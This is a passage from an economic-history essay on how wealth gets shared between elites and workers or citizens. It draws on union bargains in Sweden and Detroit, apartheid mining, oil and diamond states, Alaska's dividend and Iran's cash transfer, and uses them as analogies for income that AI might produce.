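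Unions coordinated their wage demands only later. Bengtsson's *The Origins of the Swedish Wage Bargaining Model* draws on the minutes of LO's confidential wage discussions from 1939 to 1959. Through most of the 1940s each union bargained for as much as it could get. In 1951 LO adopted a common policy, under which total wages would grow by 4% and those of badly paid groups, such as farm and forestry workers, by 9% to 10%. After the war Swedish wages rose faster than productivity, so labour's share of national income grew, which is sharing in the strong sense. This also depended on the Social Democratic party, which led nearly every government from 1932 to 1976, so the agreement was not the only cause.

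### The Treaty of Detroit

The United Auto Workers (UAW) shut down Chrysler from late January to early May 1950, mainly over pensions. General Motors (GM) was next to negotiate and made the union two offers, which Widick (1950) described at the time. One would run for three years and essentially copied the Chrysler settlement, with a pension of $100 a month at 65 for workers with 25 years' service. The other would run for five years, was worth 19 cents an hour in the first year, and added two automatic increases.

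A cost-of-living clause raised pay when prices rose, and an annual improvement factor added four cents an hour every year regardless of prices. Suppose a worker earned $1.60 an hour and prices rose by 3%. The cost-of-living clause would add about 5 cents and the improvement factor 4 cents, so real pay would rise by about 2.4%. If output per hour grew at the same rate, labour's share would stay constant. But the four cents were fixed, so they became a smaller percentage of pay as wages grew.

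The union took the longer contract, which *Fortune* magazine called the Treaty of Detroit. According to MotorCities, it cost GM about $1 billion, and the company thought predictable labour costs were worth the price. Widick adds that GM expected the economy to stay fairly stable and thought five years of peace would easily repay the cost. When the union asked for more in 1952, Time's *Wages & Salaries* reported that GM did not have to renegotiate before 1955, but the company improved the terms in 1953 anyway.

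Besides labor peace, the contracts of 1948 and 1950 gave GM continued control over production and investment. According to *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts*, the UAW had tried to win a voice in those decisions, and the contracts confined it to wages and benefits. The Saltsjöbaden agreement likewise left Swedish employers in charge of the work. In both countries, owners who needed workers were more willing to give them money than control, and they kept the right to decide which jobs machines would do.

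### Unions and inequality in the United States

Other American industries copied parts of the Detroit contract. Levy and Temin (2007), in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America*, use its nickname for the whole post-war system of strong unions, progressive taxes and a high minimum wage. They divide the median full-time worker's yearly pay and benefits by the value of yearly output per worker. This ratio was fairly steady from 1950 to the late 1970s, then fell from 0.60 in 1980 to 0.53 in 1990 and 0.43 in 2005. Between 1980 and 2005, output per hour grew 67%, but the median worker's pay and benefits grew only 19%. The share of income going to the richest 1% of tax filers rose from 8.2% to 17.4%.

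Many economists attribute this to technology that favours educated workers. Levy and Temin accept that technology and trade matter but argue that weaker institutions made their effects worse. From the early 1970s, the median male graduate's pay also fell behind productivity, and women with degrees were the only large group whose pay kept up. In 1967 a new lawyer at a leading Wall Street firm earned 14% more than the median man of similar age with a postgraduate education. By 2005 the gap was 120%, so pay had diverged widely among people with the same amount of schooling. But unions, taxes and the minimum wage all weakened in the same years, and we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

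*Unions and Inequality Over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of unions. Its survey data, mostly from Gallup polls, cover about 980,000 people and begin in 1936, decades before official surveys recorded who belonged to a union. Inequality has moved in the opposite direction to union membership for the past hundred years. Throughout the survey period, union households earned about 10% to 22% more than comparable households. When membership peaked around the middle of the century, union households had much less education than others and were more often nonwhite, so the extra pay went largely to people who would otherwise have earned little.

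Because rising equality might itself have encouraged people to join unions, Farber and colleagues looked at increases in membership that came from federal policy, namely the legalisation of unions in 1935 and the War Labor Board of the Second World War. They conclude that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. Other changes in those years, such as heavier wartime taxes on the rich, may explain some of the rest.

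Nearly 30% of American workers belonged to unions in 1955, according to Bunk, a history website. About a tenth do now. Unions can still win a great deal where their members can stop production. The UAW gave up its cost-of-living clause in 2009, when GM was going bankrupt. It won the clause back in 2023 after striking for about six weeks, along with a 25% rise in base wages by April 2028, as WardsAuto's *Proposed GM Contract Extends Union Protections* reported.

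### Did employers want to share?

Some scholars think that owners shared the gains with workers because they profited from doing so. Oded Galor and Omer Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*, argue that as industry came to need literate and skilled workers, factory owners gained from public schools even if they paid for them through taxes. They found that members of parliament from areas with more skill-intensive industries were more likely to support England's Education Act of 1902, which extended secondary schooling. The argument also fits the industrial revolution, when, Allen notes, literacy hardly rose and owners wanted machines and buildings far more than educated workers.

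Peter Swenson goes further in *Capitalists against Markets* (2002), arguing that important groups of employers in Sweden and the United States wanted a welfare state. Swedish exporters sold at world prices and could not pass higher wages on to customers, but building firms could. High pay in construction drew workers away from the exporters, who threatened lockouts until the union confederation LO restrained the building unions. Swenson thinks public benefits also helped employers, because firms that had agreed not to compete on wages were luring each other's workers with company pensions and housing. If the state provided these to everyone, the bidding would stop. In the United States, large firms that already paid for pensions had reason to welcome a law that imposed the same cost on their cheaper rivals.

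Walter Korpi's reply, *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches* (2006), distinguishes between employers who propose a reform, those who consent to it once they expect to lose, and those who oppose it. An employers' association that helps write a pension law after an election defeat looks like a supporter in the historical record. Korpi thinks most employers consented at best, and that left-wing parties and unions made them do so.

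Bengtsson tested part of Swenson's account against the LO minutes. If exporters and their unions had agreed in 1938 that export industry would set the pace for wages, the unions should have discussed it when they prepared their demands. Bengtsson finds no such discussion in the years just after 1938. When a common policy emerged in the 1950s, the union leaders described it as a duty to the wider economy, which their own party was managing. The minutes record only the unions' side, so they are weaker evidence of what the employers wanted. Bengtsson also accepts Swenson's point that Swedish employers were well organised and often compelled the unions to act.

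Under Korpi's distinction, the same employers could fall into different categories on different issues. SAF proposed the 1936 talks and wanted fewer strikes, but according to Kjellberg it discussed dismissals largely because it feared a law on them. GM drafted the five-year offer itself, just after seeing what a strike had done to Chrysler. Both had considerable influence over the form of the bargain, and the threat of strikes or legislation made it hard for them to offer nothing. Galor and Moav's employers needed less pressure, but they would pay only for what made workers more useful, and that motive gave them no reason to support people they did not expect to hire.

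### Gold mines under apartheid

South African mine owners depended heavily on workers because the gold lay deep underground in thin seams of poor ore, and it took hundreds of thousands of men to dig it out. The price of gold was fixed for long periods, so companies could not charge more to cover higher wages. They agreed on limits to black miners' pay and recruited through joint agencies, which kept competition for these workers from pushing their wages up.

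The South African state restricted black workers' alternatives. The Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying land outside reserves that made up about 7% of the country, so many families could not live from farming. Pass laws controlled where black workers could live and look for a job. Black miners worked on fixed contracts and lived in guarded compounds, and leaving before the contract ended was a crime. Labour law did not recognise their unions. Most of these restrictions existed before the National Party introduced apartheid in 1948, and apartheid tightened them.

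Francis Wilson's *Labour in the South African Gold Mines* (1972) found that black miners' real cash earnings were no higher in 1969 than in 1911. White miners in the same mines earned about 12 times as much as black miners in 1911 and about 20 times as much in 1969. White miners could join unions, change jobs and vote. In 1922 their strike over plans to give some of their jobs to cheaper black workers became an armed revolt, which the army crushed. Two years later white voters replaced the government, and in 1926 the new government reserved skilled mining jobs for whites by law. White miners had more training, which explains some of the gap, but much of their advantage came from using their freedom to organise, which black miners lacked, to keep black workers out of better jobs.

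Black miners could stop production too, and in August 1946 more than 60,000 of them went on strike for a minimum wage of ten shillings a day. Police drove them back underground and killed at least nine people, and the strike was over within a week. The mines could not have run for long without these men, but the companies did not have to bargain because the police could end the strike before it hurt the companies.

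Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011) explain in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* why scarce labour can make workers either freer or less free. When workers are scarce, each worker's output is worth more, so employers gain more from forcing people to work. Scarcity also improves the jobs that workers could get elsewhere, which makes force less profitable. This second effect is weak if the law keeps workers from taking those jobs, as South African law did.

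Two increases in the gold price show how much the mine owners' need for workers mattered. When South Africa left the gold standard at the end of 1932, the price in local currency soon rose by almost half. Profits and tax revenue soared, but black miners' pay hardly moved. The price rose far more in the 1970s, and black miners' real wages roughly tripled. By then the companies were less sure of finding enough workers. About three-quarters of black miners came from abroad, and in 1974 Malawi stopped recruitment after an air crash killed more than 70 of its miners. Mozambique, another large source, became independent in 1975. The companies had to attract South Africans, who could often earn more in factories, and in 1974 the government repealed the laws that made desertion a crime. Strikes spread through Durban's factories in 1973 and also made employers elsewhere nervous.

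Black miners' pay rose before they had a legal union. South Africa opened its system of legal bargaining to black unions in 1979, and the National Union of Mineworkers formed in 1982. In 1987 it led about 300,000 men on a three-week strike. The companies dismissed around 50,000 of them and conceded almost nothing on wages, because the gold price had fallen from its peak and plenty of unemployed men wanted the jobs. The union survived and helped make black workers a group that business and the government had to take seriously in the talks that led to the 1994 pact.

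## When wealth comes from oil and diamonds

South Africa's gold mines could not run without hundreds of thousands of miners. In Botswana, diamonds bring in most of the country's export income, but the company that mines them employs only around 6,000 people. A few thousand people can also run oil fields that fund a whole government, and a strike by anyone else does not stop production. Countries have divided this kind of income in very different ways, and it is the closest historical match to the income AI may produce if AI replaces most labour.

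### Governments that can do without taxpayers

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and collects little tax from its people's work and trade. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning in 1970, in a study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi later added that the rents come from abroad and go directly to the state, and that only a few people work to generate them while everyone else spends them or hands them out. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, points out that this definition fits most mineral exporters but not crop exporters, because crops seldom yield rents, the revenue goes to private sellers, and farming employs many people.

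To tax people, a ruler has to find out what they earn, pay collectors, and deal with those who hide their income or leave. Winning their consent is often easier, and people who consent can ask for something in return. A ruler who sells oil can skip all of this. He also has less reason to pay for schools, since he doesn't need the tax that educated people would pay, and they might organise against him.

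Kuwait shows the change fairly clearly. Before oil, the ruling Al Sabah family depended on customs duties and loans from the merchants who ran the pearl and shipping trades. In 1938 the merchants pushed the ruler into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved after about six months. After Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, the family no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal, whose work Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, who lost political influence but grew rich on state contracts and land sales.

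Ross adds that oil money can protect a ruler in other ways. The ruler can use it to buy support with jobs and subsidies, crowd out independent organisations, or pay for more soldiers and police. The economy may also grow without the schooling and skilled jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, questions the argument about taxes. He found that heavy taxes there had caused revolts, but little evidence that taxation had ever led to demands for democracy.

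Kelsall and colleagues make the related argument that a ruling coalition faces a resource constraint when it has no easy revenue from a concentrated source such as an oil field or a mine. It then has to tax, so it needs competent officials and a growing economy. A coalition with such revenue, or with foreign aid that lasts for many years, can pay its supporters and police for decades without developing either. The result was plunder where only a few groups mattered to the ruler, as in Mobutu's Zaire or in Nigeria under Sani Abacha in the 1990s, and a patronage state where many did, as in Zambia.

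On this theory, a government with oil may still share a great deal, but it has little reason to prepare for the money running short. Kelsall and colleagues leave aside rulers who have oil and also face a serious threat, such as Kuwait's, with Iraq next door, or Angola's during its civil war.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy in 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and compared the score with the country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, five years earlier. After adjusting for the earlier score, income, religion and membership of the group of rich democracies, he found that a country with oil exports one standard deviation higher scored 0.49 points lower. Fuel exports made up about 45% of the economies of Angola and Kuwait in the mid-1990s, which would lower each country's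 score by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but crops and food did not.

Poor countries lose more in these estimates. A country of 20 million people that started exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income per head was $800 beforehand, and only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

The evidence on how oil does this is weaker. Controlling for the share of revenue that comes from personal and corporate taxes shrinks the estimated effect of oil by 17%, and controlling for government consumption or military spending shrinks it by 6% or 7%, so most of the link remains unexplained. Much of the link also comes from a few neighbouring monarchies. Adding separate controls for the Arabian Peninsula and sub-Saharan Africa cuts the estimate by about 60%. Ross also reports in a footnote that the effect is no longer statistically significant with country fixed effects.

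Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed that weakness by comparing countries with themselves over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, eight had less democracy as resource income rose, 19 had more, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no "resource curse" by which natural wealth harms the countries that have it.

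Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected that the original country-by-country comparison has no control group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more democratic.

The other concerns timing. A theory about what governments do with oil money could hardly apply before they had much of it. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the rents. Governments then nationalised the industry or rewrote the contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

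The figures fit this fairly well. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships became democracies at about the same rate with or without oil. Between 1981 and 2002, a dictatorship without much oil had a 3.51% chance of becoming a democracy each year, compared with 0.74% for a major producer, defined as a country with more than $500 of oil per person. Over twenty years, that adds up to about a 51% chance for a dictatorship without much oil and 14% for a major producer.

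Andersen and Ross's result holds with country fixed effects, but its size depends on when they date the change. A rise of about $2,600 in oil income per head lowers a country's democracy score (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 1 point over five years if they date the change to 1980 and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

There is good evidence that oil money in a government's hands has helped dictators survive since about 1980, but much less that it destroys established democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries with weighted combinations of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most of them oil harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong.

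### Institutions and the resource curse

Countries rich in natural resources have also grown more slowly on average, though some, such as Norway and Botswana, have grown very fast. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, explain the difference by what a country's institutions reward. In their model, entrepreneurs choose between running a business and grabbing resource money, for example through bribery or political connections. Call *λ* the amount of resource money that each business owner gets relative to each grabber. If *λ* is 0, the grabbers take it all, and if *λ* is 1, they have no advantage. Nobody turns to grabbing as long as

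*λ* ≥ *R* / (*R* + *P*)

where *R* is the total rent from resources and *P* is what all the entrepreneurs together would earn in business. If the rent is 40 and business profits are 60, *λ* has to be at least 0.4. If a new oil field raises the rent to 140, it has to be at least 0.7. Institutions that could cope with a small mine may therefore fail when the country strikes oil.

Below the threshold, extra rent makes the country poorer. It draws entrepreneurs away from running businesses, and each departure leaves the remaining businesses with fewer customers. The lost production is larger than the added rent.

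Mehlum and his co-authors tested this on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 using ratings of corruption, the rule of law, the quality of officials, and the risk that a government would seize property or break contracts. For a country scoring 0.5, each extra 10% of national income from exporting raw materials was associated with growth about 0.7 percentage points slower per year. This slowdown shrank as institutions improved and reached zero at a score of 0.93, which 15 countries reached. Even with a perfect score, the same increase in exports was associated with growth only about 0.1 points faster.

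The test has other limits. Political Risk Services, which supplied the ratings, began issuing them in the 1980s, so fast growth could have improved the institutions instead of the other way round. The authors praise Botswana, but their data measure resource exports in 1970, a year before its first large diamond mine opened, and Botswana is not on their list of resource-rich countries. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), they add that resources may also make institutions worse, which would do further harm to a badly governed country.

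Institutions that protect investors may do nothing to give the public a claim on the rent. When Mehlum and colleagues split 42 resource-rich countries by the quality of their institutions, Venezuela was in the better half.

### Five ways of dividing the rent

The table compares how countries used the money. The shares are approximate because contracts changed over time and some governments hid their accounts.

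| Case | State's share of the rent | Whom rulers had to satisfy | Institutions before the find | What ordinary people received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 78% tax on profits, plus income from state-owned stakes | Voters, unions, employers, rural and coastal districts | Democracy, trained officials, high taxes | Public services, pensions and a savings fund worth about $350,000 per person |
| Botswana | 75–80% of mine profits | Cattle owners, chiefs, rural voters | Chiefs who held public assemblies, and a tiny state | Schools, clinics and roads; much less poverty; very unequal incomes |
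| Equatorial Guinea and Angola | 15–40% in Equatorial Guinea at first; most of it in Angola | The president's circle, the security forces | Dictatorship after colonial rule in Equatorial Guinea; Portuguese colonial rule in Angola | Very little in Equatorial Guinea; somewhat more in Angola after the war |
| Venezuela, 1958–1998 | About 65% from 1958, nearly all from 1976 | Parties, unions, business, the army, the Church | Dictatorship when oil arrived; mass parties and unions by 1958 | Public jobs, schools and subsidies, until revenue fell |
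| Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates | Nearly all since the mid-1970s | Ruling families, merchants, tribes and other citizens | Family rule, with some consultation | Citizens: jobs, housing and free services. Foreigners: wages |

### Norway and Botswana

Norway was a long-established democracy that collected over a third of national income in tax when Phillips Petroleum found the Ekofisk field in 1969. Its law also already treated natural wealth as belonging to the nation. Early in the twentieth century, when foreign investors were buying up waterfalls for hydroelectric power, parliament allowed private companies to build there only under licence, and the power stations passed to the state without payment after 60 to 80 years.

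Oil companies in Norway pay a 78% tax on their profits. Because they can deduct their costs, the state bears about 78% of the cost of a failed well, and they have kept drilling. An oil field cannot move abroad, but an AI company might be able to. The state also owns stakes in many fields and about two-thirds of Equinor, the oil company it founded in 1972 as Statoil.

Norway's parliament created a savings fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The state's net oil income goes into the fund, which invests only abroad. Under a rule adopted in 2001, governments may spend on average only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they first estimated at 4% a year and have estimated at 3% since 2017. The fund was worth about 20 trillion kroner in 2025, so 3% came to 600 billion kroner, or roughly $10,000 per Norwegian. The government spends this money on public services,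 whereas Alaska pays its residents a yearly cash dividend.

Norway's spending rule is a political guideline, and parliament could spend more in any year. But Norwegians still pay about 40% of national income in tax, so the government depends on them much as it did before oil. Norway's income Gini coefficient is about 0.25, one of the lowest in the world. Oil probably didn't cause this, since Denmark and Sweden are almost as equal. Norway seems to have fitted the new money into an existing bargain between voters, unions and employers.

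Botswana had much less to build on. When it became independent from Britain in 1966, it had about 12 kilometres of paved road and some two dozen university graduates. But Britain had governed lightly and left the Tswana chiefs in place, and by custom the chiefs heard their people's criticism in public assemblies. De Beers, the South African diamond company, found the Orapa deposit in 1967 in the home district of the first president, Seretse Khama. That year his government passed a law transferring mineral rights from the tribes to the nation. Khama's own people probably gave up the most, which made it harder for other districts to accuse him of favouritism.

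Botswana's government raised its stake in the mining company from 15% to 50% by 1975, and with taxes and royalties it collects more than three-quarters of the profits. It spent the money on roads, schools, clinics and the civil service. Mehlum and colleagues credit the country with the world's fastest growth since 1965. The share of people below the national poverty line fell from 59% in the mid-1980s to 16% in 2015–16.

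Botswana's leaders had no resource constraint once the diamonds came, so Kelsall and his co-authors' theory needs some other reason for their effort. One may be the danger from the country's neighbours. White-ruled governments surrounded it, and South African soldiers raided its capital in 1985, killing at least a dozen people. Self-interest also mattered, because many politicians and officials owned large herds of cattle and wanted roads, vets and access to European markets. Smaller farmers could use these too, just as sewers in Victorian cities served the public as well as the elite.

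Those who owned no cattle gained much less. A survey in the mid-1970s found that 45% of rural households had none, and programmes to fence and water the grazing land mostly helped owners of large herds. The mines created few jobs, and unemployment has been above 20% in recent years. Botswana's Gini coefficient fell from about 0.60 in 2009–10 to 0.53 in 2015–16, which was still among the highest in the world. Poorer households were therefore gaining faster than the average for a time. Botswana has clearly shared its diamond wealth in the weak sense. The case that it has done so in the strong sense is poor over the whole period, because after half a century of growth its incomes were about as unequal as those in countries with far worse governments. Global demand for diamonds slumped from 2023, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

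### Equatorial Guinea and Angola

Equatorial Guinea began pumping large amounts of oil in 1996. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, had killed or driven out perhaps a third of the population in the 1970s. His nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him in 1979 and relied on Moroccan troops to guard him. By the time the oil came, hardly any party, union or business group could have forced the president to share the revenue.

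Equatorial Guinea's income per head rose from a few hundred dollars to around $20,000 in 2008, not far below Portugal's. Yet a survey in 2006, near the peak of the boom, found that 77% of people lived below the national poverty line. The state also negotiated poor terms with the oil companies. The International Monetary Fund estimated in the late 1990s that it received 15% to 40% of oil revenue, compared with 45% to 90% elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2004 a US Senate inquiry found that Riggs, a bank in Washington, had held up to $700 million in accounts for the government and the ruling family. A French court later convicted President Obiang's son, the vice-president, of laundering embezzled public money. The people at the top gained more from a small share of the oil that they controlled personally than they would have from a large share that went through the state budget.

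Angola had both oil and an extreme threat, the combination that Kelsall and his co-authors leave aside. From independence in 1975 until 2002, the ruling party fought a rebel movement that South Africa and the United States supported for much of that time. Unlike in South Korea, the danger did not make the government build up the rest of the economy. Offshore oil paid for the army, so the government could survive losing much of the countryside. In the 1980s, Cuban soldiers guarded the installations of an American oil company that kept the government solvent.

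After the war, Angola's economy grew by more than 10% a year for several years, and the government rebuilt roads, railways and housing. President José Eduardo dos Santos put his daughter Isabel in charge of the state oil company in 2016. Between a third and two-fifths of Angolans were still poor by the national measure in 2018–19. The war explains part of this poverty, but Angola had more than a decade of peace and high oil prices in which to reduce it.

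### Venezuela's pact

Venezuela became a major oil exporter in the 1920s under a dictator, Juan Vicente Gómez. After a later military government fell in January 1958, the leaders of the three main non-communist parties signed a pact at Punto Fijo, a house in Caracas. They promised to respect the result of the coming election, share cabinet posts whoever won, and follow a common programme. They left out the communists, who had helped bring down the military government. Similar understandings brought in business, the unions, the army and the Church.

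Venezuela's elite bargain was unusually explicit, and oil money paid for it. Firms got low taxes and protection from imports, workers got public jobs and subsidised prices, and nobody at home had to pay. Venezuela stayed democratic through the 1960s and 1970s while soldiers took power in most of South America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that the rich fear democracy less when the state can spend oil money on the poor instead of taxing the rich. In the terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, oil reduces how much the elite lose when the poor can vote.

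Reliance on oil income also made the bargain fragile. In 1974 Venezuela's government set up a fund meant to receive half of the oil income, but it soon spent the money on state industries and then borrowed heavily. Oil prices fell in the 1980s, and the government, which had little other revenue, devalued the currency in 1983. When it raised fuel prices and bus fares in February 1989, riots broke out in the poor districts of Caracas, and soldiers and police killed hundreds of people. By 1998 income per head was about a fifth lower than twenty years before, and voters elected Hugo Chávez, a former officer who had led a failed coup and promised to end the old system.

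Each group in Venezuela's pact had kept the peace because it got something every year. Norway's parties had also agreed on how to use the oil money, but their voters paid high taxes for public services, so they could keep those services when oil prices fell. Chávez later spent much more on Venezuela's poor and saved very little. In the decade after his death in 2013, the country's economy shrank by around three-quarters and more than seven million people left.

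### Citizens and foreigners in the Gulf

Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are hard cases for any theory that says elites share wealth only when the public is useful or threatening to them. Their rulers don't need citizens' taxes and hardly need their work, yet they share a great deal with them. Kuwaiti citizens get free schools and health care, cheap electricity, housing loans and, for most who want one, a government job. The state employs roughly four-fifths of working Kuwaitis. Neither country taxes personal income. Both also save oil money for later. Kuwait began investing it abroad in 1953, long before Norway had any, and Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the Emirates' oil, has had a large fund since 1976 and now invests heavily in AI.

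Gulf rulers may have shared their oil income partly because they had few citizens, whose loyalty was cheap to buy. Equatorial Guinea also has a small population, though, and its rulers kept most of the money. The Gulf rulers had to be more careful, partly because they had rivals in their own families. In 1966 the Al Nahyan family, with British help, removed Abu Dhabi's ruler, Sheikh Shakhbut, who had been reluctant to spend the oil income, and replaced him with his brother Zayed, who spent it freely. In Kuwait the merchants and the tribes had their own leaders before oil, and the country has had an elected parliament, with interruptions, since 1963.

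Threats also gave Kuwait's rulers more reason to seek citizens' support. Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961 and invaded it in 1990. That October, the exiled Al Sabah family met leading Kuwaitis in Saudi Arabia and promised to restore the parliament, which the emir had suspended in 1986. Kuwaitis voted for a new one in 1992. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark two national anniversaries. The emir suspended parliament again in 2024. The benefits continued, but citizens now depend more on the ruler's judgement of what would make them a threat to him.

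Most residents of Kuwait and the Emirates are foreigners, who earn wages but get no share of the oil wealth. Fewer than a third of the people in Kuwait are citizens, and only about a tenth in the Emirates. Foreigners, many of them from South Asia, build the towers, staff the hospitals and clean the houses. An employer sponsors each worker's residence permit, and few foreigners can ever become citizens. Many come because they can earn more than they could at home.

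Foreign workers do indispensable work, but it gives them little power because the state can replace them. When thousands of construction workers in Dubai went on strike in 2007, the authorities announced that they would deport 4,000 of them. South Africa's mine owners had also needed workers the state could send away.

Citizens have good reason to keep the group small. If oil brings in 100 and ten people share it equally, each gets 10. If only three of them are citizens and only citizens share it, each citizen gets 33, and letting in a fourth would cost each of the three about 8. Elections therefore don't help outsiders, and some of the loudest calls for limits on foreigners have come from Kuwait's elected members of parliament. Citizenship is also less secure than it looks. Since 2024 Kuwait's government has taken it from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti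 by marriage.

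## What keeps a sharing arrangement in place

Groups win a share when the elite fears or needs them, but the elite can stop fearing or needing them, as happened in Norway in the 1920s. Whether a group then keeps its share depends on whether it can still punish the elite for breaking its promise. Kuwait's government was able to take citizenship from tens of thousands of people partly because they lost it one by one. Their neighbours kept their own jobs and housing loans, so they had little reason to object.

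### When breaking a promise pays

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Barry Weingast treats holding a government to its promises as a problem of coordination among citizens. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If he takes property from one group, its resistance requires sacrifices and fails unless the other group joins in. The other group has lost nothing, so it would rather not join, especially if the ruler gives it part of what he took.

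Citizens can escape this trap if they agree beforehand on what counts as a breach and expect one another to resist any breach, including one that hurts somebody else. A constitution or public pact helps by showing everyone what the limits are. Rulers then respect those limits out of self-interest.

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for sharing. An elite has reason to keep paying as long as

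*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of paying, *p* is the chance that the public punishes a breach, and *L* is what the punishment would cost the elite.

Suppose an elite pays 20 a year, half to pensioners and half to students. Punishment through strikes, a lost election and higher taxes would cost it 80. The chance of punishment is 40% if both groups resist and 10% if only one does. Stopping all the payments would save 20 and cost 32 on average, so the elite keeps paying. But stopping only the pensions would save 10 and, if the students don't resist, cost 8 on average. The elite could even give the students 1 of the 10 it saves and still gain. The next year it could cut off the students, who would then have to resist alone. If the students always defended the pensioners, cutting pensions would save 10 and cost 32 on average, so the elite would keep paying both groups.

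The condition leaves out anything the elite gains from paying, such as healthier workers. It also assumes that the elite knows *p*. Elites often learn how the public will react to a cut only by trying one, which gives them a reason to start with a small cut.

North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* argues that a rule has very different economic effects when the ruler can readily revise it than when he cannot.

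### Alaska's two promises

Alaska has had both kinds of rule in one programme. In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, its voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The constitution requires at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income to go into the fund, and the state may invest this principal but not spend it. The fund's investment income goes to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

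The legislature used that income to pay residents a dividend. Its first plan gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. The state paid the first dividends, of $1,000 each, in 1982. Under the formula in state law, officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21% of the total and divide half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, 600,000 people would get $3,500 each.

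Alaska's politicians long had good reason to fear cutting the dividend. When they asked voters in 1999 whether to spend some of the fund's income on government, 83% said no. But the oil price collapsed in 2014, and the state, which had no income tax or state sales tax, ran deficits of around $3 billion. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. Residents received $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected.

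A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, out of reach of a yearly veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the amendment protects money going into the fund, but that the legislature must approve any spending of the income each year, and the governor can veto it.

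Alaska's legislature has set the Permanent Fund dividend in budget negotiations since 2017 (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*). The formula still in law would have paid roughly $3,900, according to *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) by Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts.

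Alaskans punished the first cut to their Permanent Fund dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators would not fund them. When Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of other spending the next year, people who relied on the university and public health care began a campaign to remove him. Dividend supporters and users of public services both depended on the fund's income, but they disagreed about what counted as breaking the sharing arrangement. Legislators seem to worry more about voters when an election is near. Since 2020 they have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

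The principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund has not been spent, because spending it would take another constitutional amendment, which voters would have to approve. The fund held $83 billion in 2025 and paid for 50% to 60% of state operations, so Alaskans still get much of the money as public services. But when the dividend shrinks, everyone loses the same amount, which is a far larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich family's.

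### Iran's shrinking transfer

In December 2010 Iran's government sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had kept very low for decades. To make up for this, it paid 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for nearly every person in the country. For a typical household, the payments came to more than a quarter of its income. The government put the first payments into people's bank accounts before prices rose, so they could see the money though they could not yet withdraw it.

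The payment was not linked to inflation and stayed at 455,000 rials for more than eleven years. Consumer prices rose roughly tenfold over that time, so by 2021 the payment had lost about 90% of its value. Some of the old subsidy also came back, because the government let fuel prices lag behind inflation.

Cutting the payment openly proved much harder. In 2014 the government asked better-off families to give it up voluntarily, and about 73 million people, the great majority of the population, signed up to keep it. In November 2019 the government raised the price of petrol by at least 50% overnight. Protests broke out in about a hundred towns and cities, and security forces killed hundreds of people. Iranians had other grievances by then, but the contrast fits Weingast's argument, because a sudden price rise gives everyone the same reason to protest on the same day, while a payment that buys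 slightly less each month does not. The government finally raised the transfer in 2022, when it let the prices of cooking oil, eggs and chicken jump.

Linking payments to prices stops inflation from quietly eroding them, but somebody still has to defend the link. American carworkers, for example, gave up theirs in 2009.

### Pensions in autocracies

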